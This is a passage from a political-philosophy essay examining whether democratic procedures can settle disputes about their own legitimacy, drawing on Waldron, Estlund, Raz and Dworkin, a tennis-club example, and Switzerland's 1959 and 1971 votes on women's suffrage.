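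This answers the circularity objection, but only for a fixed set of options. If someone adds a third policy that would harm group Z, then group Z must also have a say. Whoever writes the ballot therefore helps to choose the voters, and writing the ballot is itself a decision that affects people. Goodin's formula is so broad partly because it covers every possible ballot. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries. Arrhenius would also allow influence to vary with the probability that a person has something at stake. Most people would then have little or no influence over most decisions, but somebody would have to estimate the probabilities.

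Whelan objected more directly that before the people affected can vote, someone must decide who they are. If the people affected should make that decision too, he wrote, there is "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible". Arrhenius replies that nobody needs to vote on who is affected, just as utilitarians don't need a majority vote on what well-being is. Who is affected is a question for moral theory and for evidence about consequences.

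Arrhenius is right that a theory can be correct without winning a vote, but the regress objection concerns what can bind people who reasonably reject the theory. In a footnote, he expects reasonable people to disagree about what counts as being relevantly affected. He suggests that everyone might ideally vote on the question, though he grants that this is impossible in practice. He therefore brings back voting to settle a question that theory was supposed to settle without it.

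He has more success with another regress. Suppose option A benefits Ann and Ben, option B benefits Cat, and each has the same amount at stake. Ben will vote for A and Cat for B, so Ann has the deciding vote. Her vote affects the other two, so perhaps all three should vote on how she votes, and then on how each of them votes about that. Arrhenius points out that every further vote would have the same voters, stakes and possible outcomes as the first. The series can go on forever without changing anything, so this regress is harmless. Whelan's regress is different because the voters at the next stage may be different people.

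Even with a fixed ballot, people can disagree about which effects should count. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her answer will affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that influence needn't mean a vote. The suitors may send flowers and poems, while the woman's interest in choosing her own husband is important enough to give her a veto. Miller goes further and denies that having an interest at stake generally gives anyone a right to take part. Job candidates have a lot at stake, and the selection committee should consider them fairly, but they shouldn't sit on it.

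Counting only serious interests wouldn't keep the electorate small either. Song observes that American trade policy may affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans more than those of many US citizens. If influence should be proportional to stakes, those Latin Americans should have more influence over the policy than those citizens. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list further questions that any full version of the principle must answer, such as whether it covers interests that a decision actually, probably or only possibly affects.

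The all-affected principle thus moves the regress to a dispute about who counts as affected. To settle that dispute, people would need to agree on which interests matter and which choices belong to individuals alone. Those are questions of justice, and people wanted to vote because they disagreed about justice.

### Including everyone subject to the law

Danes lived close to Barsebäck, but Swedish law did not govern them. On the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in the laws that bind them or that the state enforces against them. Miller thinks this captures why a vote matters. A government that imposes many laws by force shapes its subjects' lives and could dominate them, and the vote gives them some protection. The principle also seems to give the vote to far fewer people than the all-affected principle.

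Arash Abizadeh, a political philosopher, argues that the demos, the group entitled to decide, includes people outside the state's borders. A state that uses force to keep foreigners out coerces them, so it owes them a justification. Song explains that democrats usually take this to require actual participation, not just laws that the foreigners ought to accept. If Abizadeh is right, American citizens have no right to settle American immigration policy by themselves. He concludes that the demos is "inherently unbounded", and that border controls are legitimate only if citizens and foreigners can both take part in justifying them, through institutions that cross borders.

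Song rejects the reply that foreigners can avoid the coercion by staying at home, because native-born citizens never consented to their state's power either, and the threat of force applies to would-be migrants before they set out. Miller has suggested that foreigners might send representatives who could address the legislature but not vote in it. Song thinks the principle requires more. She argues that if foreigners are to have a lesser form of participation, they should at least have an equal say in deciding what form it takes. But that decision would be another vote, which would need its own electorate.

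It is also unclear what it means to be subject to a law. Arrhenius says that Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he did so without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Miller answers that a law one might hypothetically break doesn't shape one's life in the way that justifies a vote. Some American laws do apply to terrorism and drug trafficking abroad, but he thinks states should stop making such far-reaching laws, except where self-defence requires them, rather than give the whole world a vote.

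That seems sensible, but it requires deciding where a state's laws may apply before deciding who may vote on them. The all-subjected principle takes a government and its territory as given. It can therefore show why Switzerland should have let women vote, but not which state the people of Northern Ireland should belong to. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best account of being subject to the law has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the principle as part of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it in any case. If they are right, the dispute about who counts as subject to the law is part of the dispute about who counts as affected.

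### Accepting the peoples that already exist

Most democracies take their citizens from whatever state history has produced. One argument for this is that all boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, so new ones would be no better. Miller rejects this argument because redrawing boundaries has sometimes allowed populations that could not live together to form working democracies. He asks which units are likely to achieve political equality and solidarity.

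His argument from equality depends on people voting together many times. A single vote usually has winners and losers. But if the same people make a series of decisions, and their interests are connected so that the same majority doesn't always win, each person can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. Voters would lose this advantage if every decision had a new electorate, as the all-affected principle seems to recommend. Solidarity matters because it makes people more willing to obey laws they voted against, and less willing to impose laws that others would find intolerable. Song argues on similar grounds that the territorial state should set the limits of the demos.

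So Miller doesn't think a state's history is enough to justify its boundaries. Existing states often pass his test because their populations can now live together as equals, and where they can't, he accepts a case for new boundaries. This stops the regress without another vote. But unionists and nationalists in Northern Ireland could both accept his test and still disagree about which state passes it. The test also offers little help with a constitutional founding, when the people may not yet have made any decisions together.

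Appealing to nationality doesn't avoid the difficulty. Abizadeh's *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues that cultural nationalists and democrats both trace legitimate power to the people over whom it is exercised, and so neither can explain who those people are.

History is an even poorer guide to who should vote within a state. In 1959, the electorate that Swiss history had produced consisted of men. Miller could not accept that electorate, because he thinks political equality requires equal rights for all members of the demos. He cites the exclusion of women as a plain case of people having no say in laws made for them. A state's long practice of excluding women does not weaken this argument from equality.

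### Switzerland in 1959 and 1971

Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until men changed the constitution. A change needed a majority of voters nationwide and in most of the cantons, the states of the Swiss federation. Women had campaigned for the vote for decades. According to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland*, 170,400 women and 78,800 men signed a suffrage petition in 1929, and parliament backed it, but the government did not act on it.

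Swiss men first voted nationally on women's suffrage on 1 February 1959 and rejected it by 654,939 votes to 323,727 (67% to 33%). Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) reports majorities in favour in only three cantons: Geneva (60%), Neuchâtel (52%) and Vaud (51%). According to the Swiss Parliament, all three had refused to introduce women's suffrage between 1946 and 1951, so opinion there had shifted by 1959.

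On 7 February 1971, Swiss men voted again on women's suffrage and accepted it by 621,109 votes to 323,882, or 65.7%. Women had influenced the result without being able to vote. The Austrian National Library's *As if women didn’t exist* describes demonstrations and occupations of buildings from 1968 onwards, and Swissinfo's *The introduction of women’s suffrage worldwide* also mentions pressure from Europe. The number of registered voters rose from 1.65 million in February 1971 to 3.57 million by the next federal vote, in June. The men who had voted yes made up about 17% of the new electorate.

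Nobody knows what would have happened if women had voted in 1959. If they had cast as many votes as men did, about 67% of them would have had to vote yes for a national majority. Some women opposed women's suffrage, and opponents founded the Federation of Swiss Women Against Women's Suffrage that same year. Whatever the result, letting women vote on the question would have assumed that they were entitled to vote, just as leaving it to men assumed that they weren't.

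Was the second vote more legitimate than the first? The procedure was the same, and only men took part in both. Someone who thinks that the 1959 vote lacked authority because it excluded women must say the same about the vote in 1971. Beckman makes a similar point against Waldron by imagining white men voting on whether to extend the franchise to women and black people, and asking why the decision should be fair just because a majority made it. (Waldron would put such a vote in his "legitimacy-free zone".)

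A proceduralist who calls the 1971 vote more legitimate because it reached the right answer gives up the claim that procedure alone makes a decision binding. Under both the all-affected and all-subjected principles, Swiss women should have been able to vote, although supporters of these principles disagree about foreigners. But using that answer to compare the two votes means judging them by what the men decided rather than how they decided it.

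She might do better to look at who lost. The women who lost in 1959 could complain that the procedure had excluded them, but the men who lost in 1971 could not, because they had all been entitled to vote. She can therefore say that the 1971 vote gave the losing men a duty to accept women as fellow voters, while the 1959 vote gave women no duty to accept their exclusion. This difference depends on how people made the decision.

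But it is incomplete. The 23 members of the tennis club could vote to give fifty of their friends, including some who never play there, a say in every future decision. The other seventeen would have a good complaint even though they took part in that vote. To explain why the Swiss men who lost had no such complaint, the proceduralist must say that women had a claim to vote and the fifty friends don't. That claim can't come from the men's vote, because the claim is what distinguishes the men's vote from the club's.

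Events elsewhere also suggest that women's claim didn't depend on men's agreement. In Liechtenstein, men accepted women's suffrage in 1984 by 2,370 votes to 2,251. If sixty of the men who voted yes had voted no, women would have remained without the vote, but it is hard to believe they would have been any less entitled to it. In the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, women couldn't vote on cantonal matters until the end of 1990, when the Federal Court ordered the canton to let them. The men there had never agreed to it, yet the women's right to vote was surely no weaker than that of women in Zurich, who had gained the cantonal vote twenty years earlier.

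## Does the appeal to disagreement refute itself?

In 1959, two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted rejected women's suffrage. A proceduralist who believes that Swiss women had a right to vote before any man agreed to it disagrees with those men. Unless every one of them was unreasonable, she is relying on a view that some people reasonably rejected. Yet she turned to procedures because she thought that a binding decision could not rest on such a view.

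This is the charge of self-refutation, and Estlund's version of it is the most exact.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Estlund finds three claims in Waldron's *Law and Disagreement*:

- No Reasonable Objection: political power is legitimate only if it has some basis to which nobody can reasonably object.
- Deep Disagreement: people can reasonably object to every position about what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires.
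- Fair Proceduralism: a decision has authority if citizens reach it by deliberation and majority vote, in a way that is fair to all of them and to all points of view.

Any two of these claims are compatible, but the three together are not. Suppose the tennis club's vote on fees has authority. No Reasonable Objection requires its authority to have a basis nobody can reasonably reject. The fair proceduralist says the basis is that the vote was fair and fair votes bind. But that is a position about fairness and legitimacy, so by Deep Disagreement somebody can reasonably reject it, and the vote has no authority after all.

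The same reasoning defeats every other basis for political authority, including the founder's word, the advice of experts and the true theory of justice. No Reasonable Objection and Deep Disagreement therefore lead to philosophical anarchism, the view that no claim to political authority is legitimate. This contradicts Fair Proceduralism, which implies that some such claims are legitimate.

The argument assumes that any basis for power must be a position about fairness, justice or legitimacy. This seems safe to assume, because a plain fact, such as that people will fight unless somebody decides, creates no duty to obey by itself. Someone has to add that preventing a fight is a good enough reason to obey, and that is a position about legitimacy, which people can dispute.

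### Does Waldron hold all three?

Waldron clearly accepts Fair Proceduralism, since he thinks that majority decisions oblige citizens to obey. He never states No Reasonable Objection in those words, but he writes that authority must be justifiable to each person it claims to bind, including many who are mistaken. Estlund also cites an earlier essay in which Waldron argued that liberal justification requires some idea of reasonableness. In that essay, Waldron was also sympathetic to basing legitimacy on what everyone who meets minimal moral criteria would accept.

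Waldron also argues as if he accepted the principle. Eisgruber discusses Waldron's reply to the political theorist Charles Beitz, who held that equal respect depends on how a state treats people as well as how it makes decisions. Waldron answered that people disagree about which outcomes are respectful, so a procedure with one answer built into it would fail to respect everyone who holds another. This objection works only if people's reasonable rejection of a basis makes it unusable.

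The evidence for Deep Disagreement is weaker. Estlund admits that Waldron never asserts it, but says he "seems committed to it". Estlund collects passages in which Waldron expects people to go on disagreeing in good faith, denies that one party to a dispute about rights must be corrupt or morally blind, and writes, "My theme in all this is reasonable disagreement". These passages show that Waldron thinks reasonable disagreement is very common, but not that he thinks it extends to every possible account of legitimacy.

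Still, Waldron could not comfortably say where it stops. He warns against treating the views of conscientious citizens as so defective that a theory of legitimacy can ignore them. In his 2006 reply to critics, he adds that it is usually a mistake to see an opponent's view of rights as a cover for self-interest or class interest. Given these views, he can't easily dismiss the seventeen tennis players who want a two-thirds rule.

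Estlund suspects that Waldron has another motive for extending disagreement so far. If one account of fair democratic procedure were beyond reasonable objection, a supreme court might claim to understand it better than the citizens do, and overrule them. Estlund answers that people could agree on such an account and still reasonably doubt that judges would apply it better than a legislature would. So Waldron could limit Deep Disagreement without giving up his case against judicial review.

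### Making people pay what they don't owe

Waldron replied to an earlier version of this argument at a conference in Berkeley in April 1999. According to Estlund, Waldron proposed that only the duty to obey must be justifiable to each person. On this view, a citizen has no duty to obey laws that the state can't justify to him, but the state may still enforce them against him, even if his objection is reasonable.

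If the seventeen reasonably reject simple-majority voting, then on this view they do nothing wrong by slipping onto the courts without paying the new fee, and the club does nothing wrong by locking them out until they pay. Fair Proceduralism would explain why the club may enforce the fee, and the seventeen could still reasonably reject Fair Proceduralism.

Estlund accepts that a permission to enforce and a duty to obey do not always go together, as in his stop-sign example. But he sees no reason to demand justifiability for one and not the other. If the state may coerce people who reasonably reject its grounds for doing so, it could have enforced the best laws from the start, "whatever they are", without anyone needing to vote. If the flat fee really is the just one, the seventeen could rightly collect it from the twenty-three, provided they controlled the courts.

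Estlund's other objection is that if the demand for justifiability limits the duty to obey, it should limit coercion too, because the reason for the demand applies to both. He calls the demand an "anti-boss principle", under which nobody has authority over other people unless those people could accept it while being reasonable. People who force others to pay are bossing them about at least as much as people who only tell them that they ought to.

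This seems right, although Estlund goes slightly too far in saying that the need for majority voting would never arise. If everyone may enforce the best laws, people will fight over whose laws are best and will need some way to settle the matter. But that is Hobbes's argument, and it supports any decision-maker people will tolerate. Eisgruber points out that Waldron differs from Hobbes by adding that the procedure must show equal respect for persons. The seventeen can accept that requirement and still deny that a simple majority meets it.

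The proposal also weakens the authority claim where the proceduralist most needs it. The claim was meant to explain why the losers owe the fee, but members who reasonably reject simple-majority voting would have no duty to pay. Those who accept it would have a duty, but many of them would have paid anyway.

### Christiano's dilemma

Waldron might instead give up Deep Disagreement, but Christiano argues that this would create another problem. If people reasonably disagree about everything, they also reasonably disagree about Waldron's own account of legitimacy. If they reasonably disagree about less than Waldron thinks, he hasn't refuted his rivals, who hold that some of the existing disagreement about justice is unreasonable.

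*Defending the Majoritarian Case Against Judicial Review* (Verdin 2012) describes one such rival, Ronald Dworkin, as holding that some claims about treating people as equals are beyond reasonable disagreement and that institutions should secure them. Waldron replies that people reasonably disagree about such claims. But once Waldron says that some conscientious people are unreasonable to reject majority voting, Dworkin can say the same of some who reject his account of equality.

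To escape the dilemma, Waldron needs a reason why disagreement about justice is always reasonable while disagreement about procedure is not. Verdin offers one in an undergraduate thesis. He grants that people dispute the use of majority voting in particular settings, but thinks it is uncontroversial as a general principle for deciding what to do when people disagree. He assumes that everyone has some basic rights, whatever those are. Since nobody has special access to the truth about which rights they are, he argues, everyone has an equal right to take part in deciding.

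Most members of the tennis club would probably accept an equal right to take part. But the seventeen accept that right and still want a two-thirds rule, so they would object to the step from equal participation to a simple majority. The 21 voters with three options could also agree on equal ballots and still disagree about which of four rules to use. The more general a principle is, the easier it is to believe that nobody reasonably rejects it, and the less it settles. Estlund notes similarly that the principles fail to justify any actual power unless at least one way of putting them into practice is beyond reasonable objection.

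An abstract principle of equality still rules out giving anyone two votes, and it rules out the all-male Swiss electorate of 1959. A proceduralist could say that people are unreasonable to reject equality but reasonable to disagree about which egalitarian procedure is best. That distinction is plausible, but she would still need to explain why the procedure the club used binds members who reasonably prefer another.

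### Legislatures, courts and neutrality

Mac Amhlaigh (2020), in *Friend or Foe?*, restates a charge that he first made in 2016 against political constitutionalists, who would let legislatures and not courts have the final say on what constitutional rights mean. His main targets are Waldron and Bellamy. In Bellamy's summary, the 2016 charge was that political constitutionalists must hold that disagreement goes all the way down, and that this is self-defeating, because it leaves them no basis for preferring political processes to legal ones. (Bellamy replies that they need only hold that politics goes all the way down.)

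In the later article, Mac Amhlaigh says that people disagree about policy and about what rights protect, such as whether freedom of expression covers hate speech. They also disagree about whether a legislature is the fairest body to settle such questions, which he thinks political constitutionalists neglect. Waldron supports legislatures by appealing to fairness, voice and participation, while Bellamy calls legislative decision-making a neutral way to resolve the disagreement. Mac Amhlaigh replies that favouring legislatures is one of the contested positions, so it can't be neutral between them. He calls the mistake "political moralism", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for bringing to politics a moral view that is supposed to be prior to it.

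The charge of "neglect" is unfair to Waldron, who discusses disagreement about procedures at length and concedes that it can leave people without a legitimate way to decide. But the complaint about neutrality is sound. Eisgruber had already called the step from disagreement to majority rule a non sequitur. He agrees with Waldron that every view of fair procedure is controversial and favours some people's opinions over others'. But majority rule is itself one view of what equal respect requires, and Eisgruber says almost everybody rejects its unrestricted form.

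None of this gives an advantage to courts. People dispute judicial review at least as much as they dispute legislative supremacy, so controversy either disqualifies both or leaves people to compare them on their merits. Mac Amhlaigh thinks legislative supremacy is partly defensible, as one feature of a regime that already has a minimal kind of legitimacy, and he doesn't conclude that courts should have the final say.

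### Does it matter whether the disagreement is reasonable?

Estlund and Christiano both rely on a distinction between reasonable and unreasonable disagreement. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Disagreement in politics* (1998), asks why only reasonable people should count. If a government's authority depends on agreement, he argues, it should depend on everyone's agreement. Laws affect people with unreasonable views as much as anyone else, and holding an unreasonable view is not in itself a moral fault.

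The usual answer is that governments should respect people as agents who can direct their own lives by reasoning, and that unreasonable people don't respond to reasons. Raz thinks this confuses unreasonable people with unreasonable beliefs. Unreasonable people cling to their views despite the evidence. An unreasonable belief is one that is plainly false given the evidence available to experts, and a reasonable person may hold it. For example, someone who learned creationism at school and at home, and who knows no other science, might be more reasonable to believe it than to reject it.

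So rejecting a principle, even a true and well-supported one, is not good evidence that someone is unreasonable. Raz adds that Western societies are now so diverse that any view current in them could reasonably be held by someone. If so, a theory of legitimacy that discounts only unreasonable people will discount almost no one's political views.

The philosopher David Enoch, one of the critics Waldron answered in 2006, reached Raz's conclusion by a different argument. He held that disagreement counts whether or not it is reasonable.

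If Raz and Enoch are right, the regress objection has to change. Its claim that people disagree about procedures becomes easy to prove, since examples of actual disagreement are enough. But its claim that a rejected basis cannot bind becomes absurd, because the citizen who rejects every law that doesn't make him king could again veto them all. Raz thinks authority doesn't depend on agreement. Disagreement can still matter in practice, because unreasonable opponents may make a law impossible to enforce or corrupt the officials who try to enforce it. A government has to take that into account, but it can do so without granting that they have a good objection.

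### Limiting how deep disagreement goes

Estlund recommends giving up Deep Disagreement. We would then have to accept that at least one account of legitimacy is beyond reasonable objection, even though people would still object to it. He compares this with Rawls's hope for a consensus among reasonable citizens, which Waldron calls "dewy-eyed". Estlund replies that Rawls's followers don't expect everyone to agree about anything important, only that the remaining disagreement on some fundamental matters will be unreasonable. He adds that Waldron must expect the same if he wants any authority to be legitimate.

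Every account of legitimacy, including Fair Proceduralism, faces objections that are neither crazy nor vicious. A more generous standard, which counted only crazy or vicious objections as unreasonable, would therefore lead back to anarchism. So the proceduralist must say that some sane and decent people are unreasonable about how to make decisions. Estlund accepts that this may look unseemly.

In the tennis club, she would have to call the seventeen unreasonable, but their preference for a two-thirds rule looks no worse than the other side's preference for a simple majority. She would also face Christiano's dilemma, since defenders of a theory of justice could dismiss their own opponents in the same way. Raz's argument raises another difficulty. Even if she shows that the seventeen's belief is unreasonable, they may be reasonable people, and the demand for justifiability was meant to respect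 people, not beliefs. Estlund also doubts that Fair Proceduralism is the right account to protect from objection, because a coin flip is fair too.

### Accepting the anarchist conclusion

A philosophical anarchist can keep both No Reasonable Objection and Deep Disagreement, and Estlund's argument does not show that she would be wrong. Estlund sets the merits of anarchism aside and assumes that Waldron would want to avoid it. Raz likewise objects only that anarchism defeats the purpose of theorists who make legitimacy depend on agreement, since they want to show that governments in diverse societies can be legitimate.

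The tennis club could carry on under anarchism. Members might pay the new fee because they want to keep the courts, and a vote might be a convenient way to set the amount. Anarchists also don't have to think murder is permissible, since people can have a duty not to kill that doesn't depend on the law.

A state would have more trouble. Raz imagines a murderous fanatic who rejects its authority on principle. If the state has authority only over people who could accept its grounds while keeping their fundamental beliefs, then it has none over the fanatic, and its ban on murder doesn't apply to him. Since the rule of law allows the state to act against people only under laws that apply to them, the state would lack authority even to protect others from him. A theorist could reply that the fanatic is unreasonable and doesn't count, but she would then have to explain why, and she might have to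 exclude less frightening dissenters too.

An anarchist might hold the milder view that a decision binds only the people who accept its basis. Raz finds this troubling too, because Nazis and religious extremists are part of the reason everyone else wants a government with authority. No version of anarchism helps Waldron, because if no institution has authority, a legislature has no better claim to obedience than a court, and his argument against judicial review loses its point.

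### Weakening the demand for justifiability

A proceduralist might keep the demand but exempt her own theory, saying that nothing controversial except this principle itself may justify a constitution. Raz grants that this is consistent, but asks why controversy should disqualify every principle except hers, and he isn't sure there is a good reason. Waldron points out that people have to choose a procedure anyway, but that doesn't justify the exemption. The club's members have to choose a fee too, and he doesn't allow them to settle it by relying on a disputed view of justice.

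She could also drop the demand altogether, as Raz and Eisgruber would. Eisgruber thinks that a question can have a best answer even when no answer is neutral, and that people should argue for an answer on its merits. Raz thinks that respecting people's capacity to reason means explaining policies to them, protecting their freedom of speech and listening to their objections, and that a government can do all this while acting on true beliefs they dispute.

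He supports this by arguing that someone who favours a law because it is just doesn't treat her own belief as a reason for it. Her reason is that the law is just, and if she is wrong about that, she had no such reason. If she holds back merely because another person disagrees, she treats that person's belief as a reason, although she didn't treat her own belief as one.

If the proceduralist drops the demand for justifiability, she avoids the inconsistency Estlund describes, and the regress objection loses its claim that a basis people reasonably reject cannot bind them. But she also can no longer reject a theory of justice merely because people reasonably disagree about it, which was her quickest argument for voting. She has to persuade the twenty-three, who think they know the just fee, that giving everyone an equal vote matters more than getting the fee right.

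Raz shows that a principle of avoiding controversy is self-defeating if it is absolute and covers everything, because the principle is itself controversial and so excludes itself. It would not exclude itself in a society where everybody accepted it. But a government could adopt a weaker principle, treating controversy as a disadvantage and avoiding disputed grounds unless the disadvantages of avoiding them are too great. This principle doesn't exclude itself. Raz allows that a state may be right to avoid a disputed policy even when people also dispute the decision to avoid it, since they may care less about the second dispute.

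This seems the easiest way for the proceduralist to avoid the inconsistency. If the club's members care a lot about fees and only a little about voting rules, they have a good reason to base the decision on a disputed voting rule rather than a disputed theory of fair fees. But this reason depends on what people care about, and it can favor the opposite choice. In Switzerland, the dispute about who could vote was more serious than most disputes about what to enact. Where nearly everyone accepts a principle of justice, such as a ban on slavery, a government would cause less controversy by relying on that principle than by holding a vote under a procedure that many people reject.

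## Can a procedure decide fairly whether to keep itself?

A proceduralist who drops the demand for justifiability can defend a disputed voting rule on its merits. If her opponents aren't persuaded, she will probably propose a vote, but the group's only voting rule may be the one in dispute. In the tennis club, a simple majority would vote to keep simple-majority voting, and the seventeen would still be unconvinced.

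Dworkin thought that a vote on whether to keep a rule, taken under that same rule, could not show that the rule was fair. He proposed choosing institutions by the quality of their decisions instead. Waldron's reply is the fullest defence of using a procedure to decide whether to keep it.

### Dworkin's results-driven test

Dworkin's argument starts from his conception of democracy, which he contrasts with a majoritarian one, as Flores explains in *Ronald Dworkin's Justice for Hedgehogs*. On the majoritarian conception, a majority that ignores a minority's interests acts unjustly but no less democratically. On the partnership conception, which Dworkin prefers, people govern themselves as full partners, so a majority's decision is democratic only if certain conditions protect each person's standing as a partner.

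People disagree about what conditions a vote must meet to be valid. A vote can't settle whether those conditions have been met, because anyone who thinks they haven't will think this vote invalid too. Dworkin accepted that citizens may need a procedure for choosing between constitutions, but in a note that Waldron quotes, he called such a procedure "exactly what a theory of democracy cannot provide".

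So in *Freedom's Law* (1996) Dworkin judged procedures by their results. Suppose an elected legislature bans flag-burning and a court strikes the ban down. Dworkin thinks that if the ban violated a right that democracy requires, the country is more democratic without it. If the court was wrong, democracy suffers, but no more than when a legislature makes the same kind of mistake and the law stands. He concludes that such questions should go to whichever institution is "best calculated to produce the best answers", which could be a court in one country and a legislature in another.

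Dworkin didn't extend this to every decision. He granted that if experts could overrule the legislature on income tax and always made the tax fairer, the people would still have lost some self-government. He thought questions about democracy were different because answering one correctly makes the country more democratic.

Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms* illustrates the test with racist speech. Some people think political equality requires a ban on it, and others think a ban violates political equality. A country is democratic in this respect under Dworkin's standard if it adopts whichever policy is correct, and under a procedural standard if it chooses the policy democratically. But people who think racist speech silences its targets may doubt that a vote held without a ban was democratic, so the procedural standard doesn't avoid the dispute.

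### Who can apply the test?

Waldron's libertarian and social democrat would pick different institutions by the results-driven test. Waldron adds that even if they now agreed on the right results, they must have used some procedure to get from disagreement to agreement. They presumably didn't choose that procedure by its results, since they had not yet agreed on which results were right, so the results-driven test also leads to a regress.

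A defender of Dworkin could answer that citizens don't have to apply the test together. Each can ask which institution is likely to do best and argue for it, and one of them may be right. This seems true, and Waldron allows that individuals have their own opinions about results. But the test then guides what each citizen should argue for, and the citizens still need a way to decide between their arguments.

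The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh also defended a results-based view in a 2003 reply to Waldron. She valued the right to participate, but thought the justice of political decisions was the fundamental criterion for judging institutions. Hickey (2024), in *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves (in ‘Neo-Elyian’ Clothing)*, objects that this approach treats a question of legitimacy as one of justice. He would ask how citizens might come to accept a decision that they still think is wrong. Promising them good results is a poor answer to that question, because they disagree that the results are good.

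Perhaps Dworkin never meant the test so simply. *Waldron and Dworkin on Judicial Review* (2024) argues that he knew nobody could prove to everyone which answers about rights are correct, and so can't have wanted to give power to whoever answers most accurately. On this reading, a court gets better "results" when it filters out preferences that are incompatible with treating people as equals, such as racial prejudice. The article also points out that Dworkin kept defending judicial review after the Supreme Court became more conservative and made decisions he disliked.

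This reading makes Dworkin's view more attractive, but it doesn't answer Waldron, because people disagree about which preferences are prejudices. In Louisiana, for example, each side said the other's map treated voters unequally because of race.

### The Queen's electoral reform

Even if everyone could recognise the right answer, Waldron thinks it would matter who gave it. He imagines that Britain has been arguing about proportional representation, its politicians can't resolve the issue, and the Queen loses patience. She decrees that elections will use the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. New Zealand settled a similar question by two referendums, with about a year of public education and debate between them. Waldron thinks the Queen's decree would be a less democratic way to settle the question, even if the new system really were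 more democratic than the old one.

Waldron argues that the Queen's breach of the constitution was serious because she took a decision that belonged to the people or their representatives. The breach was therefore not the only problem with what she did. Citizens who ask for an equal say in a question can't be refused because the question is about democracy.

The example refutes Dworkin's claim that democracy loses nothing when a decision about democracy is correct, but it doesn't show how much democracy loses. Waldron admits that a good decision by an unaccountable body also has a democratic benefit, and in some cases the benefit might outweigh the loss. If the Queen had decreed votes for women in a country where only men could vote, most democrats would probably think the loss worth accepting.

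The contrast with a referendum also helps Waldron more than a contrast with a legislature would. Waldron complains that judicial review denies ordinary citizens a vote in the final decision, but Eisgruber points out that Americans don't vote on bills in Congress either. When he was writing, 535 members of Congress represented more than 260 million people. A legislature is more accountable than a queen, but its members have a personal interest in disputes about how they should be elected.

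Waldron also replies that courts face the same circularity. Dworkin had argued that a society whose majority shows contempt for a minority is illegitimate. If so, Waldron says, no institution there can speak for the whole community, and the minority has as much reason to worry about how judges are chosen as about how laws are made. He concludes that if majority decisions would be illegitimate without a certain right, then usually any political decision would be.

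Some defects do not affect all institutions equally. Contempt for a minority would affect every institution, but badly drawn districts affect a legislature more directly than a court whose judges are not chosen through those districts. Such a court may be able to judge the legislature's defect without sharing it, although it would still lack the authority that comes from giving everyone a say.

### Voting on a disputed right

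Waldron thinks that whether a majority vote about the conditions of majority voting is circular depends on where people start. He imagines two factions who disagree about whether a "right to X" is necessary for legitimate majority decisions.

Suppose the members of a tennis club disagree about whether to have a right to an open debate before every vote. Some think a vote without a debate binds nobody, and the rest think debates are a waste of time.

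| Do members have the right now? | What the majority votes for | What the right's defenders can say about the vote |
|---|---|---|
| No | To go on without it | It was invalid, because there was no debate |
| No | To introduce it | It was invalid for the same reason, even though they won |
| Yes | To abolish it | It was valid, but later votes won't be |

In the first case the vote begs the question. The members who want debates think that a vote without one has no authority, and their opponents can't refute them by holding another vote without a debate. Waldron argues that nobody can use the vote's authority to settle a dispute about whether the vote has any. His argument doesn't assume that the members who want debates are right.

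The second case is less obvious. The members who want debates will probably accept their victory without mentioning how they got it, but by their own standard the vote is as invalid as it would have been if they had lost.

In the third case, the club debates whether to abolish debates and then votes to abolish them. The defenders of debate got everything they say a legitimate vote requires, so Waldron thinks they can't call the result illegitimate. Their complaint is about later votes, including any vote to bring debates back.

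So by their standard, the club can legitimately give up debates but can't legitimately restore them by a vote. Waldron takes this as further evidence that the vote to abolish a right wasn't circular. But a vote can be objectionable without being circular. Members who join next year will never have had a vote that followed a debate, and they could reasonably ask why earlier members were entitled to deny them one. The loss would be worse if X were the right to vote itself.

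Flanagan's *Elected Monarchs?* argues that proceduralists face a dilemma. If political equality is mainly about choosing the text of the laws, they have to deny that some robust forms of representative government are democratic. If it is mainly about choosing the procedure for settling disputes, they have to accept that an elected dictatorship is democratic. Waldron's third case brings proceduralists closer to the second problem. He could say that citizens would be wrong to elect a dictator, and that the dictator's later decisions would lack legitimacy, but his argument gives him no reason to call the election itself question-begging.

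The first case also has a limit, because if anyone could make a vote question-begging by naming a missing condition, every vote would be question-begging. The citizen who accepts only laws that make him king could object that he wasn't king when the votes were counted. Waldron avoids part of this problem by noting that many rights associated with democracy are incidental to its legitimacy, and that people can argue about them without doubting the whole system. But to dismiss the would-be king's objection and not that of the defenders of debate, he needs a view about which conditions people can reasonably think essential. That raises Estlund's question again of where reasonable disagreement stops.

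### When nobody has the authority to decide

The first of these cases can leave people in Waldron's "legitimacy-free zone", like the men voting on whether women may vote. Waldron doesn't think that a king or a court gains the right to decide just because the men lack it. There may be no shared standard that would make any decision legitimate, so in practice people may have to use whatever procedure others will go along with.

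Eisgruber finds this needlessly depressing, since people can still argue for the best answer when no procedure is neutral. He is surely right that people in the zone have reasons for what they do. A Swiss man voting in 1971 didn't have to choose arbitrarily, because he could see that women had a strong claim to vote. But Waldron is talking about authority, and having the best answer is different from having the authority to impose it on people who disagree. Waldron concedes, in effect, that only the settlement claim is available in the zone. A decision there can end the dispute, but no procedure gives the losers a duty to obey it.

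This is a large concession for a proceduralist, and how large depends on how often people are in the zone. Most established democracies have been out of it for decades if only disputes about who may vote at all put people there, but they are seldom out of it if a serious dispute about districts, campaign finance or second chambers is enough.

### Using a rule without endorsing it

Suppose people use procedure A to decide whether to keep A or replace it with B. Critics say this privileges A. Waldron answers that to decide by A "is simply to use it". He thinks people can accept the result for practical purposes and leave open whether A is legitimate.

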